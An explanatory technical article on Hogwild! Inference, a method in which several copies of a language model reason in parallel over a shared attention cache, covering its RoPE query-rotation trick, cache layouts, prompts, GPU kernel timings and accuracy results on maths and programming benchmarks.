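# Hogwild! Inference and parallel reasoning in a shared attention cache

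## The proposal and the problem it addresses

Hogwild! Inference runs several copies of one large language model on the same problem at once, and each copy can read what the others write as they write it. The aim is to reach a correct answer sooner. The copies share one memory of the text, and a prompt asks them to divide the work among themselves, with no parts assigned in advance. The method requires no training and changes only how an existing model runs. Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Hogwild! Inference* on 8 April 2025. The nine researchers come from the Russian technology company Yandex, HSE University in Moscow and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria). The fourth version of their paper dates from 17 November 2025, and they presented it the following month at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

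### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. One run of the model, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model can't generate the thousandth token before the 999th, because the 999th is part of the input for the thousandth.

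Each layer of the model relates the new token to the earlier ones through a calculation called attention. The layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the new token's query q with the key k of each earlier token, and a large product means that the earlier token matters for what comes next. The layer then averages the values v, giving more weight to the tokens that scored high:

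output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Once a passage's keys and values are in the cache, the model has in effect read the passage, whoever wrote it. Hogwild! Inference depends on this: a copy that can attend to another copy's cache entries has access to that copy's text without processing it afresh.

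On their own, the products q·k would not reflect word order, so most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their product unchanged, so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they are in the text. Stored keys therefore include a position, which is a problem when two copies need the same passage at different places in their text. Hogwild! Inference handles this by rotating the queries to match.

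### Slow text on idle hardware

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, often thousands of tokens. Rodionov and colleagues note on their project page that OpenAI's o3 model needed tens of minutes per task for its well-known results on the ARC puzzles. Very little of that time is spent on arithmetic. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of GPT-3's weights alone as 350 gigabytes. Fetching takes longer than multiplying, so the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. *Learning to Keep a Promise* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that training uses 40–60% of a chip's peak arithmetic throughput, while text generation typically uses less than 20%.

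When one forward pass extends several texts by a token each, the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for all the texts, but too many tokens slow the pass down. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the limit as the largest number of positions N for which a pass takes at most 20% longer than a pass with one. In the large matrix layers of an ordinary model, the chip performs about 2bN/s operations per byte fetched, where b is the number of requests it is serving and s is the number of bytes per weight. Extra positions add almost no time until that figure reaches the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch a byte. If that number is 100 and the weights are two bytes each, the estimated limit is about 100 positions for a single request, but only about six each for sixteen requests.

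Measurements confirm this for those layers. In attention, and in models that route tokens to specialised sub-networks, He and colleagues found that the limit depends more on how the software pads its work into fixed-size blocks, and that the simple estimate can be up to 23 times too high. A few extra tokens per pass still add little time for one user on one machine. A provider that already fills its passes with other customers' requests has much less spare capacity, and Ning and colleagues say the same condition applies to their own speed-ups. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, also attributes the waste to small batches, and adds that long reasoning creates a second bottleneck because the KV cache grows with every token.

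### Earlier ways of running copies in parallel

Researchers had been running several copies of a language model on the same question for some years before Hogwild! Inference. In the simplest arrangement, the copies never communicate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve the same problem many times, with enough randomness that the solutions differed, and took the most common final answer. Correct solutions tend to agree more than wrong ones do. Voting over 40 solutions per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Voting requires answers that can be matched and counted, which rules out most open-ended writing. It also saves no time, because every copy works through the whole problem and, as Rodionov and colleagues point out,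 the vote has to wait for the slowest.

Multi-agent debate also lets copies of a model read each other's answers. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) first had each copy answer alone, then repeatedly added the other copies' answers to its prompt and asked it to update its own. Three copies debating for two rounds solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among copies. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which is impossible with a vote. So a copy can benefit from reading another copy's reasoning.

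Rodionov and colleagues accept that debate improves answers, although they note that better prompting of a single model can offset the advantage. They object mainly to the time debate takes, because at least one copy must still solve the entire problem and each copy must then process the others' text as new input. Du and colleagues concede that debate requires more computation.

Skeleton-of-Thought was designed to speed up generation. The model first writes an outline of three to ten points, each a few words long. Separate requests then expand all the points in parallel, and the software joins the results. Ning and colleagues found that the method more than doubled the speed of eight of the twelve models they tried, with a maximum speed-up of 2.39 times. The gain depends on being able to expand each point independently. Answer quality was good on general-knowledge and role-play questions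 but relatively poor on maths and coding, where a later step needs the details of an earlier one. Ning and colleagues call such questions fundamentally challenging for their method, and built a router that sends them to ordinary generation. Rodionov and colleagues add that the outline is fixed, so a copy of the model cannot change the plan if it proves wrong partway through.

PASTA, the system in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, lets the model choose what to split. Jin and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B to insert a "promise" tag wherever part of the answer could be written independently, giving that part's topic and estimated length. The software starts a new thread for that part while the main thread carries on. At a "sync" tag, the main thread waits for all the others to finish, and only then can it attend to what they wrote. On 805 everyday instructions, different versions of the trained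 model ran between 1.21 and 1.93 times as fast as ordinary generation. The quality score rose by 2.2% for the slowest version and fell by 7.1% for the fastest.

A worked example from the PASTA paper shows the drawback. The main thread reaches its sync tag at step 3, but the two side threads finish at steps 22 and 34. The main thread is therefore idle for about thirty steps, and the quicker side thread cannot take over any of the slower one's work. Rodionov and colleagues object to this waiting because if a sub-task turns out harder than expected, everything else waits until it is done.

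Rodionov and colleagues grant that a more elaborate scheme could repair each of these faults, but they don't attempt one because the faults are so numerous that they doubt any fixed scheme is the right approach. Their case is strongest against Skeleton-of-Thought, whose inventors report that it fails on step-by-step problems. It is weaker against PASTA. PASTA's design does cause waiting, but the time wasted depends on how unequal the sub-tasks are, and the PASTA tests used everyday instructions, not long mathematical reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues compare Hogwild! Inference experimentally with Self-Consistency and Skeleton-of-Thought but not with debate or PASTA, so they support their objections to those two only by argument.

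### The hypothesis

People who solve a problem together seldom follow one scheme throughout. In *Parallel LLM Inference*, a set of slides on the work, co-author Yakushev notes that they re-plan as they go, drop tasks halfway, switch to another approach and debate strategy. Rodionov and colleagues suppose that reasoning models, which already make and revise plans when working alone, can do something similar. They argue that if several copies could see each other's progress, the copies could also divide the work and change that division as the problem unfolds, without outside rules or extra training.

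The copies of the model, which the paper calls workers, all run the same weights and receive the same instructions. These instructions give splitting the problem, checking each other's results and trying different approaches as options, and leave the choice to the workers. In each forward pass, every worker writes one token, which the others can attend to immediately. The project page compares this to several people editing one online document.

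The paper illustrates the idea with a small task in which two workers, named Alice and Bob in the prompt, compute x² + x⁴ for x = 1, 2 and 3. Alice suggests deciding how to collaborate, Bob proposes to take x = 1 and x = 3 and leave x = 2 to Alice, and Alice accepts. These three finished messages sit in a common history that both workers read. Both then start calculating at the same time, Alice with x = 2 and Bob with x = 1, and each can read the other's unfinished line as well as its own.

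Rodionov and colleagues wrote this exchange to explain the method, and it is an easy case. The three sums are independent, so Skeleton-of-Thought could have split them equally well, and the negotiation is longer than the arithmetic. The methods would differ if the middle sum were a long calculation and Alice made an early mistake in it. Under Skeleton-of-Thought or PASTA, no other worker would read her calculation until it was complete. In Hogwild! Inference, Bob could point out the mistake in his next tokens, or he could finish x = 1 and x = 3 and take on part of the remaining work.

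Models might not use such openings in practice. The workers might ignore each other, repeat the same calculation, or use their tokens on pleasantries. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models can focus so heavily on their current line of text that they miss a solution another worker has already written, so the software periodically inserts a question about whether the workers are duplicating work. In the tests, most models reached correct answers in fewer consecutive forward passes with two workers than with one, but the smallest lost track of the task.

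### The name

The method is named after *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011), a technique for speeding up stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its parameters a little after each randomly chosen example. Several processors can share this work by updating the same parameters in memory. Standard practice was for each processor to lock the memory before writing, so that no two could overwrite each other, but processors then spent much of their time waiting for locks. *HOGWILD!* removes the locks. Each processor reads whatever values are in memory, computes its adjustment and writes it back, even if another processor has changed the values in between.

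This works when the problem is sparse, meaning each example involves only a few of the parameters, because collisions are then rare and do little damage. Niu and colleagues proved that the speed-up in such cases is nearly proportional to the number of processors, as long as that number stays below roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters. For a hundred million parameters, that limit is about a hundred processors. Christopher Ré, one of the four authors, explained in Stanford HAI's *How a “Crazy Idea” Overturned the Conventional Rules of Machine Learning* (2020) that he chose the name because he found the phrase "going hog-wild" funny, and that he thought an exclamation mark would improve it.

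Rodionov and colleagues say they took from the 2011 method the idea of applying each update as soon as it exists. That part of the comparison holds, because their workers also share one memory without taking turns, and none waits for another to finish a paragraph before continuing. Like a processor in the 2011 method, a worker may act on information that is about to change, for instance if it builds on a half-written line that another worker then retracts.

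The two methods differ in other respects. The 2011 processors run at their own pace and can overwrite each other's results. Hogwild! workers advance in step, one token per forward pass, and each adds only to its own text, so nothing gets overwritten. Their work can still conflict in content, as when two workers do the same calculation or pursue incompatible plans. Niu and colleagues could treat overwrites as small errors that later updates correct, and they had a theorem giving the conditions under which this was safe. Hogwild! Inference has no such theorem, and workers can correct conflicts only by reading each other's text.

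## How the workers share one cache, and how fast it runs

### One generation step

Suppose Alice and Bob are each partway through a paragraph. The shared cache then has three blocks: a common block with the prompt and all finished paragraphs, and one block for each worker's unfinished text. To extend both texts, the software runs the last token of each through the model as a batch, as a server does with requests from two customers.

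In every layer, the software appends Alice's new key and value to her block and Bob's to his, and the model then calculates attention over all three blocks for both workers. Bob's newest token can therefore attend to Alice's newest token in the same pass, before the later layers have processed either. In an ordinary batch, each request can attend only to its own cache. The software picks both workers' next tokens simultaneously at the end of the pass, so neither choice can depend on the other, but both workers can read the two new tokens in the next pass.

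Each worker's view has the blocks in a different order. Alice's view starts with the common block, followed by Bob's text and then her own. Bob's view has the common block, Alice's text and then his own. A worker's own text has to come last because a language model continues whatever is at the end of its input. With three workers A, B and C, the order for B is the common block, A's text, C's text and then B's own.

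The same passage therefore has a different position in each view, and the positions keep changing. Every token Bob writes pushes Alice's whole paragraph one place further along in her view. The software could encode each new token separately for every view, but the work would rise steeply with the number of workers. In each pass, n workers write n new tokens, and each token needs n versions, which makes n² encodings. Each encoding must also attend to the other workers' new tokens, whose number grows with n. Rodionov and colleagues therefore give the work per step as O(n³), so doubling the number of workers doubles the new text but multiplies this part of the work by eight.

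### Rotating queries instead of keys

Hogwild! Inference encodes each token once and corrects its position during attention. Write R(m) for the RoPE rotation that belongs to position m. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position p is

(R(m)q)·(R(p)k) = q·(R(p − m)k).

Only the difference p − m matters, a property that *RoFormer* (2021), which introduced RoPE, built into the method. RoPE does not change the values. As *RoVE* (2026) points out, they contain no information about a token's position relative to the query, so the same stored values can serve every view.

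The software stores the keys of each block as if the block began at position 0, so the key with index j in its block is stored as R(j)k. If the block begins at position s in Alice's view, that key's position in her view is s + j, and

(R(m)q)·(R(s + j)k) = (R(m − s)q)·(R(j)k).

The left side is the score the model would compute if the text really stood in that order. The right side uses the stored key as it is and rotates the query to m − s, its distance from the start of the block. Since j no longer affects the query's rotation, one rotated query serves every key in the block. For the whole cache, let C, B and A stand for the common block, Bob's and Alice's, and let ρ(x, i) be x rotated to position i. The identity is then

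ρ(q, i_q)·[ρ(K_C, i_C), ρ(K_B, i_B), ρ(K_A, i_A)] = [ρ(q, i_q − i_C)·K_C, ρ(q, i_q − i_B)·K_B, ρ(q, i_q − i_A)·K_A],

where i_q is the query's position in Alice's view, i_C, i_B and i_A are the positions at which the blocks start, and the brackets join the scores into one list. Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, use the same identity to let a model think and answer at the same time.

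Suppose the common block has 100 tokens, Alice has written 10 and Bob has written 12, and ignore the short headings between blocks. Positions start at 0, so in Alice's view the common block covers positions 0 to 99, Bob's text 100 to 111 and her own 112 to 121. Her newest token, at position 121, is 121 places from the start of the common block, 21 from the start of Bob's text and 9 from the start of her own. In Bob's view, his newest token is also at position 121, but his text starts at 110.

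| Query rotated to | Common block | Other worker's block | Own block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's newest token | 121 | 21 | 9 |
| Bob's newest token | 121 | 21 | 11 |

For example, the key for Bob's fifth token has index 4 in his block. In Alice's view, that token is at position 104, 17 places before her newest token. With the query rotated to 21 and the key stored at 4, the difference is also 17.

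The example needs six rotations, and n workers need n(n + 1), so four workers need 20. The number grows with the square of n, but each rotation changes only one short vector, while attention compares the query with every token in the cache. The angles are the same in all layers, so the software computes their sines and cosines once per pass. In the first version of the paper, the software rotated the stored blocks instead, which required building a rearranged copy of the cache for each worker, one layer at a time to limit memory use. Rotating the queries avoids these copies.

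### What the rotation does not correct

The positional identity is exact, apart from rounding. It requires two rotations in a row to equal one rotation through the sum of their angles. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for running models on longer texts than they were trained for, relies on the same property and notes that any extra scaling by position would break it. *Jet-Long* also notes that such a correction restores the positions of cached keys but doesn't recompute the model's internal states or the values, so the result differs from reading the text again.

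The difference comes from the deeper layers. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token itself and its position. From the second layer on, it also depends on what the token attended to in the layers below. If Alice and Bob start their paragraphs in the same pass, Alice's fifth token attends to Bob's first five, and Bob's fifth token attends to Alice's first five. In a text written in sequence, one of these two tokens would come first and could not attend to the other, so no sequential run could produce this cache. The tested models learned from sequential text, and only experiments can show whether they can read such a cache.

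Putting cached text at the correct positions is not always enough to keep a model's answers accurate. In *KV Packet*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that process documents separately, store the caches and later join them. Rotating each key once puts the documents at the right positions with almost no computation, but the model's answers still become much worse because it encoded each document without the ones before it. Hogwild! workers have an advantage here because they attend to each other's text while they write. Chen and colleagues suspect that much of the damage arises at the joins between documents. They trained eight artificial tokens to go before each document and eight to go after it, which in most of their tests brought accuracy close to that of a full re-reading. Hogwild! Inference uses only ordinary text headings at its joins, with no training.

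Re-encoding finished text in sequence would not fully solve the problem either. Suppose Alice used one of Bob's results while both were mid-paragraph, and the software later re-encoded her paragraph before his. Her paragraph would then be encoded without the result it was based on, which Rodionov and colleagues warn can break some of the model's internal representations. They tried re-encoding in one of their ablations, tests that change or remove one part of a method.

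Rodionov and colleagues also describe how to reconstruct the attention pattern of a concurrent run. For every pass, the software would have to record each query's distance from each block and the number of tokens in that block. For n workers and t passes, this comes to 2tn(n + 1) whole numbers, or 49,152 for two workers and 4,096 passes, which is tiny compared with the cache. With this record, the model could process all the passes in parallel. They suggest using this method to train models to work together and to resume a run after a server fails.

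### Three cache layouts

Query rotation works with any order of blocks, and Rodionov and colleagues tried three layouts. In the contiguous layout, each worker adds to its own block, and the others can read every token as it appears. This is the simplest layout, but because each worker's output stays together, a reply can end up thousands of tokens away from the remark it answers.

The interleaved layout resembles a group chat. Each worker writes a reasoning step in private, and when the step is complete, the software appends it to a common history that all workers read. Workers don't wait for each other, and even one in the middle of a sentence can attend to the new text from its next pass on. The drawback is that other workers can't see a mistake or a duplicated calculation until the step containing it is complete.

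The combined layout is the main one in the paper. It keeps the common history and also lets the workers read each other's unfinished steps token by token. The example with Alice and Bob uses this layout.

A step ends when the model writes a blank line directly after a full stop, question mark or similar sentence ending. A blank line after a comma, colon or semicolon doesn't count, and a step can't end inside an unfinished code block. When a step ends, the software moves its keys and values to the end of the common history and empties the worker's own block. The software has to rotate stored keys only during this move, because their positions change. In the worked example, if Alice finishes her 10-token paragraph, its keys move from positions 0–9 of her block to positions 100–109 of the common history.

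Nothing moves in Bob's view at that moment, because Alice's paragraph already came directly after the common block. In Alice's view, the paragraph moves from after Bob's unfinished text to before it. She then starts her next paragraph directly below Bob's current line, like someone who has just posted a message and can see what the other person is typing.

### The prompts

The shared cache lets the workers read each other's text but gives them no reason to use it, so a system prompt tells the model that two assistants, Alice and Bob, are writing their thoughts at the same time and may choose how to work together. The prompt also describes the three headings in the text, which mark past steps, the other assistant's work in progress and the worker's own work in progress. Every step begins with the worker's name and a number. The prompt explains that the other assistant's latest step will be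 incomplete and will grow in the background, and it tells a worker to switch tasks as soon as it notices it is repeating the other's work.

All the workers' steps go into a single reply in the model's usual chat format. For reasoning models, the reply has to begin with the marker that opens the model's thinking. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds the marker automatically, and the researchers add it by hand for other reasoning models.

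The second part of the prompting is the question about duplicated work. About every 1,024 generated tokens, the software starts the worker's next step with "Quick check: am I doing redundant work? (yes/no):" and lets the model continue from there. The question can only influence what the worker writes next, so a worker that answers yes doesn't have to change course. One reply in Yakushev's slides is "yes, but that's okay". Rodionov and colleagues don't claim that their prompts are the best possible, and they suggest that a model trained to collaborate might not need the question.

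If the budget runs out before the workers give a final answer, the software inserts a sentence stating that time is limited and an answer is due now. The model then completes that sentence with all the workers' text in its context, much as if the last worker were answering for the group.

### The GPU kernel

Each piece of the shared cache needs a differently rotated query, but ordinary attention software takes only one query per new token. Rodionov and colleagues therefore wrote their own GPU kernel, the low-level program that runs the calculation on the chip. Apart from the differently rotated queries, their cache resembles the paged caches of existing inference software, which also keep keys and values in separate pieces.

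The main difficulty is keeping the whole GPU busy. Each layer divides attention among several heads, which have their own queries but share a smaller number of sets of keys and values. Assigning each set to one processor would let the kernel read the cache from memory only once, but there can be far fewer sets than processors, so most of the GPU would sit idle. The kernel therefore divides each set among several processors and combines their partial results in a second stage that takes little compute, as the earlier technique Flash-Decoding does. Cache blocks can range from a few dozen tokens for an unfinished paragraph to thousands for a common history, so the kernel ignores block boundaries and gives every processor the same number of cache entries.

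### Measured speed

Rodionov and colleagues timed the kernel on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, using a version of QwQ-32B quantized to store its weights at lower precision. The single worker ran on FlashAttention 2, a standard fast implementation of attention.

| | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second at length 4,096 | 19.7 | 36.1 | 69.1 |
| Time per forward pass at length 4,096 | 50.9 ms | 55.4 ms | 57.9 ms |
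| Tokens per second at length 16,384 | 18.3 | 34.3 | 60.3 |
| Time per forward pass at length 16,384 | 54.5 ms | 58.3 ms | 66.4 ms |
| Attention per layer at length 16,384 | 100 µs | 140 µs | 203 µs |
| Setup per forward pass | none | 1.9 ms | 3.9 ms |

At 4,096 tokens, four workers write 3.5 times as many tokens per second as one, and each pass takes 14%, or 7.0 ms, longer. Almost all of the extra time comes from setup and attention, which are in the table's last two rows. In the setup, the software prepares the data structures for the blocks once per pass, which adds 3.9 ms. Attention happens in each of the model's 64 layers, and the Hogwild! figures for it include the query rotations. It takes 35 µs per layer for one worker and 82 µs for four, which adds 3.0 ms over all the layers. The large matrix layers process the three extra tokens in almost no additional time.

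Attention takes more computation on longer texts. At 16,384 tokens, attention takes twice as long with four workers as with one, and the whole pass takes 22% longer. That is slightly over the 20% slowdown that He and colleagues allow when they count parallelism as free. Rodionov and colleagues also report on their conference poster that GPU utilisation rose from 25% to 72%.

Generating more tokens per second produces a correct answer sooner only if those tokens replace work that a single worker would otherwise have done. Rodionov and colleagues report that four workers generate 4,096 tokens in 61.3 seconds, compared with 206.5 seconds for one, but each of the four writes only about 1,024 of them. Four copies that never communicated would also write four tokens per pass, and the timings don't include that comparison, so the gain in throughput shows that sharing a cache adds little overhead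 but not that it is useful.

The same measurements show that extra workers would delay the answer to a problem that can't be divided. If a solution needs 4,096 tokens in strict sequence, one worker takes 206.5 seconds to write it. Two workers take 228.0 seconds to write 4,096 tokens each, and four take 239.2 seconds, so the answer would arrive 10% and 16% later, respectively. To break even at this length, collaboration has to cut the number of consecutive passes by about 9% with two workers and 14% with four.

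Rodionov and colleagues ran most of their accuracy tests on older, slower code and counted forward passes instead of seconds. In one timed comparison on LIMO, a set of difficult maths problems, two workers reached higher accuracy than one in the same time, using the same quantized model and GPU. For four workers, the poster reports a speed-up of up to 2.8 times with no loss of accuracy, which is less than the 3.2 to 3.6 times increase in tokens per second.

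## Accuracy tests and transcripts of the workers

### Equal budgets and forced answers

Two workers save time only if they need about 9% fewer consecutive passes than one worker, so Rodionov and colleagues compared how many problems each set-up solved within the same number of passes. Two workers can write up to twice as much text as one in those passes, so a higher score means that answers arrive sooner, though the total computation may still be greater.

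Many runs reach the end of the budget without an answer. The software then inserts its sentence about limited time and lets the model write 16 more tokens for most maths problems, 64 for olympiad problems and 1,024 for programming tasks, where the answer is a whole program. If the answer is already somewhere in the text, QwQ-32B almost always finds it. Otherwise it guesses or replies that the answer is unknown. The software does the same for the single worker. In an early test on LIMO with 4,096 passes, the forced answer raised the single worker's accuracy from 15.6% to 48.4%.

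The simplest test used 128 bundles of five GSM8K questions, which workers could divide up without understanding the problems. In transcripts from the first version of this test, the workers almost always spent their first few steps agreeing on who would do what. With four workers, the first to finish often took the fifth question. Workers with nothing left to do stalled or checked another worker's answer. These bundles suit a fixed scheme such as Skeleton-of-Thought just as well. For one bundle of four questions, it produced an outline with one point per question.

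### LIMO and the ablations

LIMO is a harder test of collaboration. Its problems take thousands of tokens to solve, and there is seldom an obvious way to divide the work at the start, although separate cases or equations often emerge later. The final paper plots accuracy on all 817 problems as curves, but the first version gives percentages for 512 of them.

| Accuracy on 512 LIMO problems, % | 1,024 passes | 4,096 passes | 8,192 passes |
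|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, no forced answer | 0.0 | 15.6 | 44.3 |
| One worker | 13.7 | 48.4 | 76.2 |
| Two workers, no communication | 16.4 | 52.3 | 79.3 |
| Hogwild!, contiguous layout | 31.4 | 68.2 | 83.8 |
| Hogwild!, interleaved layout | 11.9 | 67.0 | 88.7 |
| Hogwild!, combined layout | 29.7 | 72.3 | 89.1 |

The most informative comparison is with two workers that never communicate, because both set-ups write the same number of tokens in the same number of passes. At 4,096 passes, letting the workers read each other's text raised accuracy by 20 points. Two separate workers are a weak baseline, since a vote between two can't settle a disagreement. Still, writing more text without sharing it raised accuracy by only about four points over a single worker.

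With 8,192 passes, the combined layout almost matched the 89.65% that one worker reached with 16,384. With 4,096 passes it scored 72.3%, while one worker that wrote the same amount of text over 8,192 passes scored 76.2%. The workers therefore wasted some tokens by collaborating, but far fewer than if they had repeated each other.

The layouts differ most at the two ends of the table. The contiguous layout did best of the three with 1,024 passes and worst with 8,192. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that once each worker has written thousands of tokens, it becomes harder for the others to notice and react to new text. With the interleaved layout, in which workers read only finished steps, two workers did worse than one at first but caught up later, perhaps because they needed more time to settle on a strategy. The ablations in the final paper had the same pattern.

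Removing the question about redundant work lowered accuracy for a given budget. A single worker with the collaboration prompt did about as well as ordinary generation, and slightly worse at small budgets, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Rodionov and colleagues also plotted a version that re-encoded finished steps instead of rotating their stored keys. They drew no explicit conclusion from that curve and kept the rotation.

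Three and four workers were more accurate than two. Six were more accurate still at small budgets but levelled off at a somewhat lower accuracy than smaller groups. The length of the text may be a cause, since six workers write 49,152 tokens in 8,192 passes and QwQ-32B was trained on sequences of limited length. Rodionov and colleagues had not enabled YaRN, a technique that adapts a model to longer texts. They also consider it possible that the LIMO problems don't divide well among six workers, or that the prompt doesn't suit larger groups. They did not run a test to distinguish these explanations.

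### OlympiadBench and the time saved

The tests used 675 maths and 236 physics competition problems from OlympiadBench. Rodionov and colleagues extended the budget for QwQ-32B to 16,384 passes to see whether the advantage would persist in longer runs.

| Accuracy, % | Maths, one worker | Maths, two workers | Physics, one worker | Physics, two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 passes | 40.89 | 52.0 | 22.89 | 27.12 |
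| 4,096 passes | 57.0 | 60.89 | 26.0 | 33.20 |
| 8,192 passes | 65.33 | 66.52 | 31.44 | 38.09 |
| 12,288 passes | 69.78 | 70.81 | 34.17 | 38.67 |
| 16,384 passes | 74.81 | 75.26 | 36.12 | 39.03 |

In maths, Hogwild! Inference's lead shrinks from 75 problems at the smallest budget to three at the largest, 508 against 505. Both scores were still rising, so a shortage of problems the model could solve doesn't explain the decline. The decline fits a limitation Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge, that the method is less robust in longer contexts. In physics, the lead is greatest at middle budgets and still almost three points at the largest.

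Rodionov and colleagues don't compare one and two workers at equal numbers of tokens, but the same figures allow it. Two workers with 2,048 passes write as much as one with 4,096. The pair scores 52.0% in maths, against 57.0% for the single worker, and 27.12% against 26.0% in physics. Doubling both budgets gives 60.89% against 65.33% in maths and 33.20% against 31.44% in physics, and doubling them again leaves the order unchanged. For a provider that pays for every token, two workers are therefore a worse choice for these maths problems than one worker with twice as many passes. In physics, two workers solve three to five more problems out of 236.

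Two workers reach 60.89% in maths after 4,096 passes. One worker scores 57.0% at that point and 63.11% after 6,144 passes, so by linear interpolation it would reach 60.89% after about 5,400, or 1.3 times as many. Each pass takes about 10% longer with two workers, so a rough estimate of their speedup is 1.2 times. The same calculation gives a speedup of 1.5 times at a budget of 2,048 passes and practically none at 12,288, where one worker needs only 7% more passes to match two.

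In physics, one worker would need about 9,800 passes to match the accuracy that two workers reach in 4,096, or 2.4 times as many. Dividing the work perfectly between two workers would only halve the number of passes, so a larger gain would require them to help each other in some other way, such as by making corrections. But accuracy in physics rises so slowly with additional passes that a difference of a few problems corresponds to thousands of passes. The gain beyond a factor of two depends on about four problems.

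Differences of this size could be due to chance. The standard error is about 1.7 points for a score near 75% on 675 problems, and about 3.1 points for a score near 35% on 236 problems. Two workers lead at every budget in both subjects, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but weaker evidence if the scores at different budgets come from the same runs. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) studies this problem in agents that share a record of earlier attempts. It compares methods task by task and counts wins, losses and ties. On tasks that both methods had failed at the first attempt, its tests detected no benefit from coordination, but there were too few tasks to distinguish no effect from slight harm. The OlympiadBench tables give only totals, so they don't show how many problems each set-up solved that the other missed.

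### Programming and other models

Two workers also solved a larger share of problems at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks from which the tests used 279. On their poster, Rodionov and colleagues report this improvement for QwQ-32B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Self-Consistency did unexpectedly well because its two copies could always write up to 1,024 extra tokens at the end, while Hogwild! Inference and the single worker could do so only if they had produced no answer. When Rodionov and colleagues always allowed Hogwild! Inference the extra tokens, its advantage grew too, but they published the weaker figures to keep the procedure the same as on their other tasks.

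The largest models tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both worked on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. Their results broadly matched those for QwQ-32B. But the competition has only 30 problems a year, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-1.7B was unstable with two workers and could score lower than it did with one. Training it to collaborate might help, but Rodionov and colleagues didn't try. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B showed some signs of collaboration. This matters to anyone who wants to repeat the tests on consumer hardware, because a single experiment with Qwen3-235B used 40 servers for about 25 hours.

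Among models large enough for the method to work, size doesn't reliably predict how well they collaborate. On the physics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B with two workers plateaued, but the accuracy of smaller Qwen3 models did not. Rodionov and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are better collaborators, since some other difference between the models could explain the results.

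### What the workers wrote

The final paper prints a transcript in which Alice and Bob compute √(31·30·29·28 + 1). Alice looks for a general pattern, while Bob multiplies the numbers. He gets 930 × 812 = 755,160, adds 1 and guesses that the root is 869. To check, he squares 870 − 1 and arrives at 755,161, as required. Alice meanwhile tries small cases. Her first formula fails for n = 5, but she then finds that

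n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) + 1 = (n(n − 3) + 1)²

holds for n = 4 and n = 5, and for n = 31 it gives 869 again. Each worker notices that the other's result agrees.

The exchange is a good example of cross-checking, but it saved no time, because Bob had the answer and a sound check before Alice found her formula. Alice's formula is correct for every n, but she tested it on two small cases and didn't prove it. When the software's prompt has Bob consider whether he is doing redundant work, he replies "no, since Alice is also confirming the pattern", though her confirming it is more a reason to think the work is redundant.

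A transcript in the first version of the paper shows more division of labour. The workers have to find the smallest possible sum of the squares of 350 numbers, each 1, 2, 3 or 4, whose sum is 513 and whose fourth powers add up to 4,745. Both write out the same equations and derive the same simplified one, 5n₃ + 21n₄ = 195, where n₃ and n₄ count the threes and fours. When asked about redundancy, Bob acknowledges that Alice is already working on it and tries something else, without success.

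Alice then finds that n₄ can only be 0 or 5. Bob sees that she has started on the first case and takes the second. Her case gives 917 and his gives 905, which is the answer. Neither worker could have planned this split before Alice found the two cases, but it came late and saved only a short calculation. Bob states the answer in his ninth step, and Alice is still confirming it in her seventeenth.

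Shorter excerpts show how workers respond to the redundancy question. In one, Bob notices that Alice is already calculating the x-coordinate of a point A, so he finds the coordinates of another point instead. In another, he sees that she is computing the third term of a sequence and starts looking for a pattern in the recurrence. Sometimes the question is unnecessary, as when Bob replies that he is working on point D and Alice on point G, and carries on. In other excerpts, the workers don't answer yes or no, and one continues with "Let me proceed to set up the equation" and another with "Let me continue".

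The literal answer can also be misleading. Alice once answers no, then remarks that Bob is working on the same product and changes her approach, so counting only the yes answers would miss some cases where the question worked. Rodionov and colleagues say that models often detect redundant work when asked, but they don't give a rate, and they chose these excerpts to illustrate different reactions.

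### Scoring the collaboration

Rodionov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate collaboration in the transcripts from 1 to 6. They compared workers that couldn't read each other's text with workers under step-wise and token-wise synchronization. At level 1, the workers solve the problem separately, even if they exchange greetings. At level 3, they refer to each other's ideas a few times, mostly to check them. At level 4, they have regular discussions and share some of the work beyond one solving and the other checking. At level 5, they change plans together and rarely repeat each other. GPT-4o was instructed to reserve level 6 for exceptional cases.

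Before each rating, the software joined each worker's paragraphs into one continuous text, so that short fragments alone wouldn't make a transcript look more like a conversation. Each transcript's final score was the average of three GPT-4o ratings. Token-wise synchronization scored highest, which agrees with the LIMO results at small budgets, where workers that saw only finished steps were slow to coordinate.

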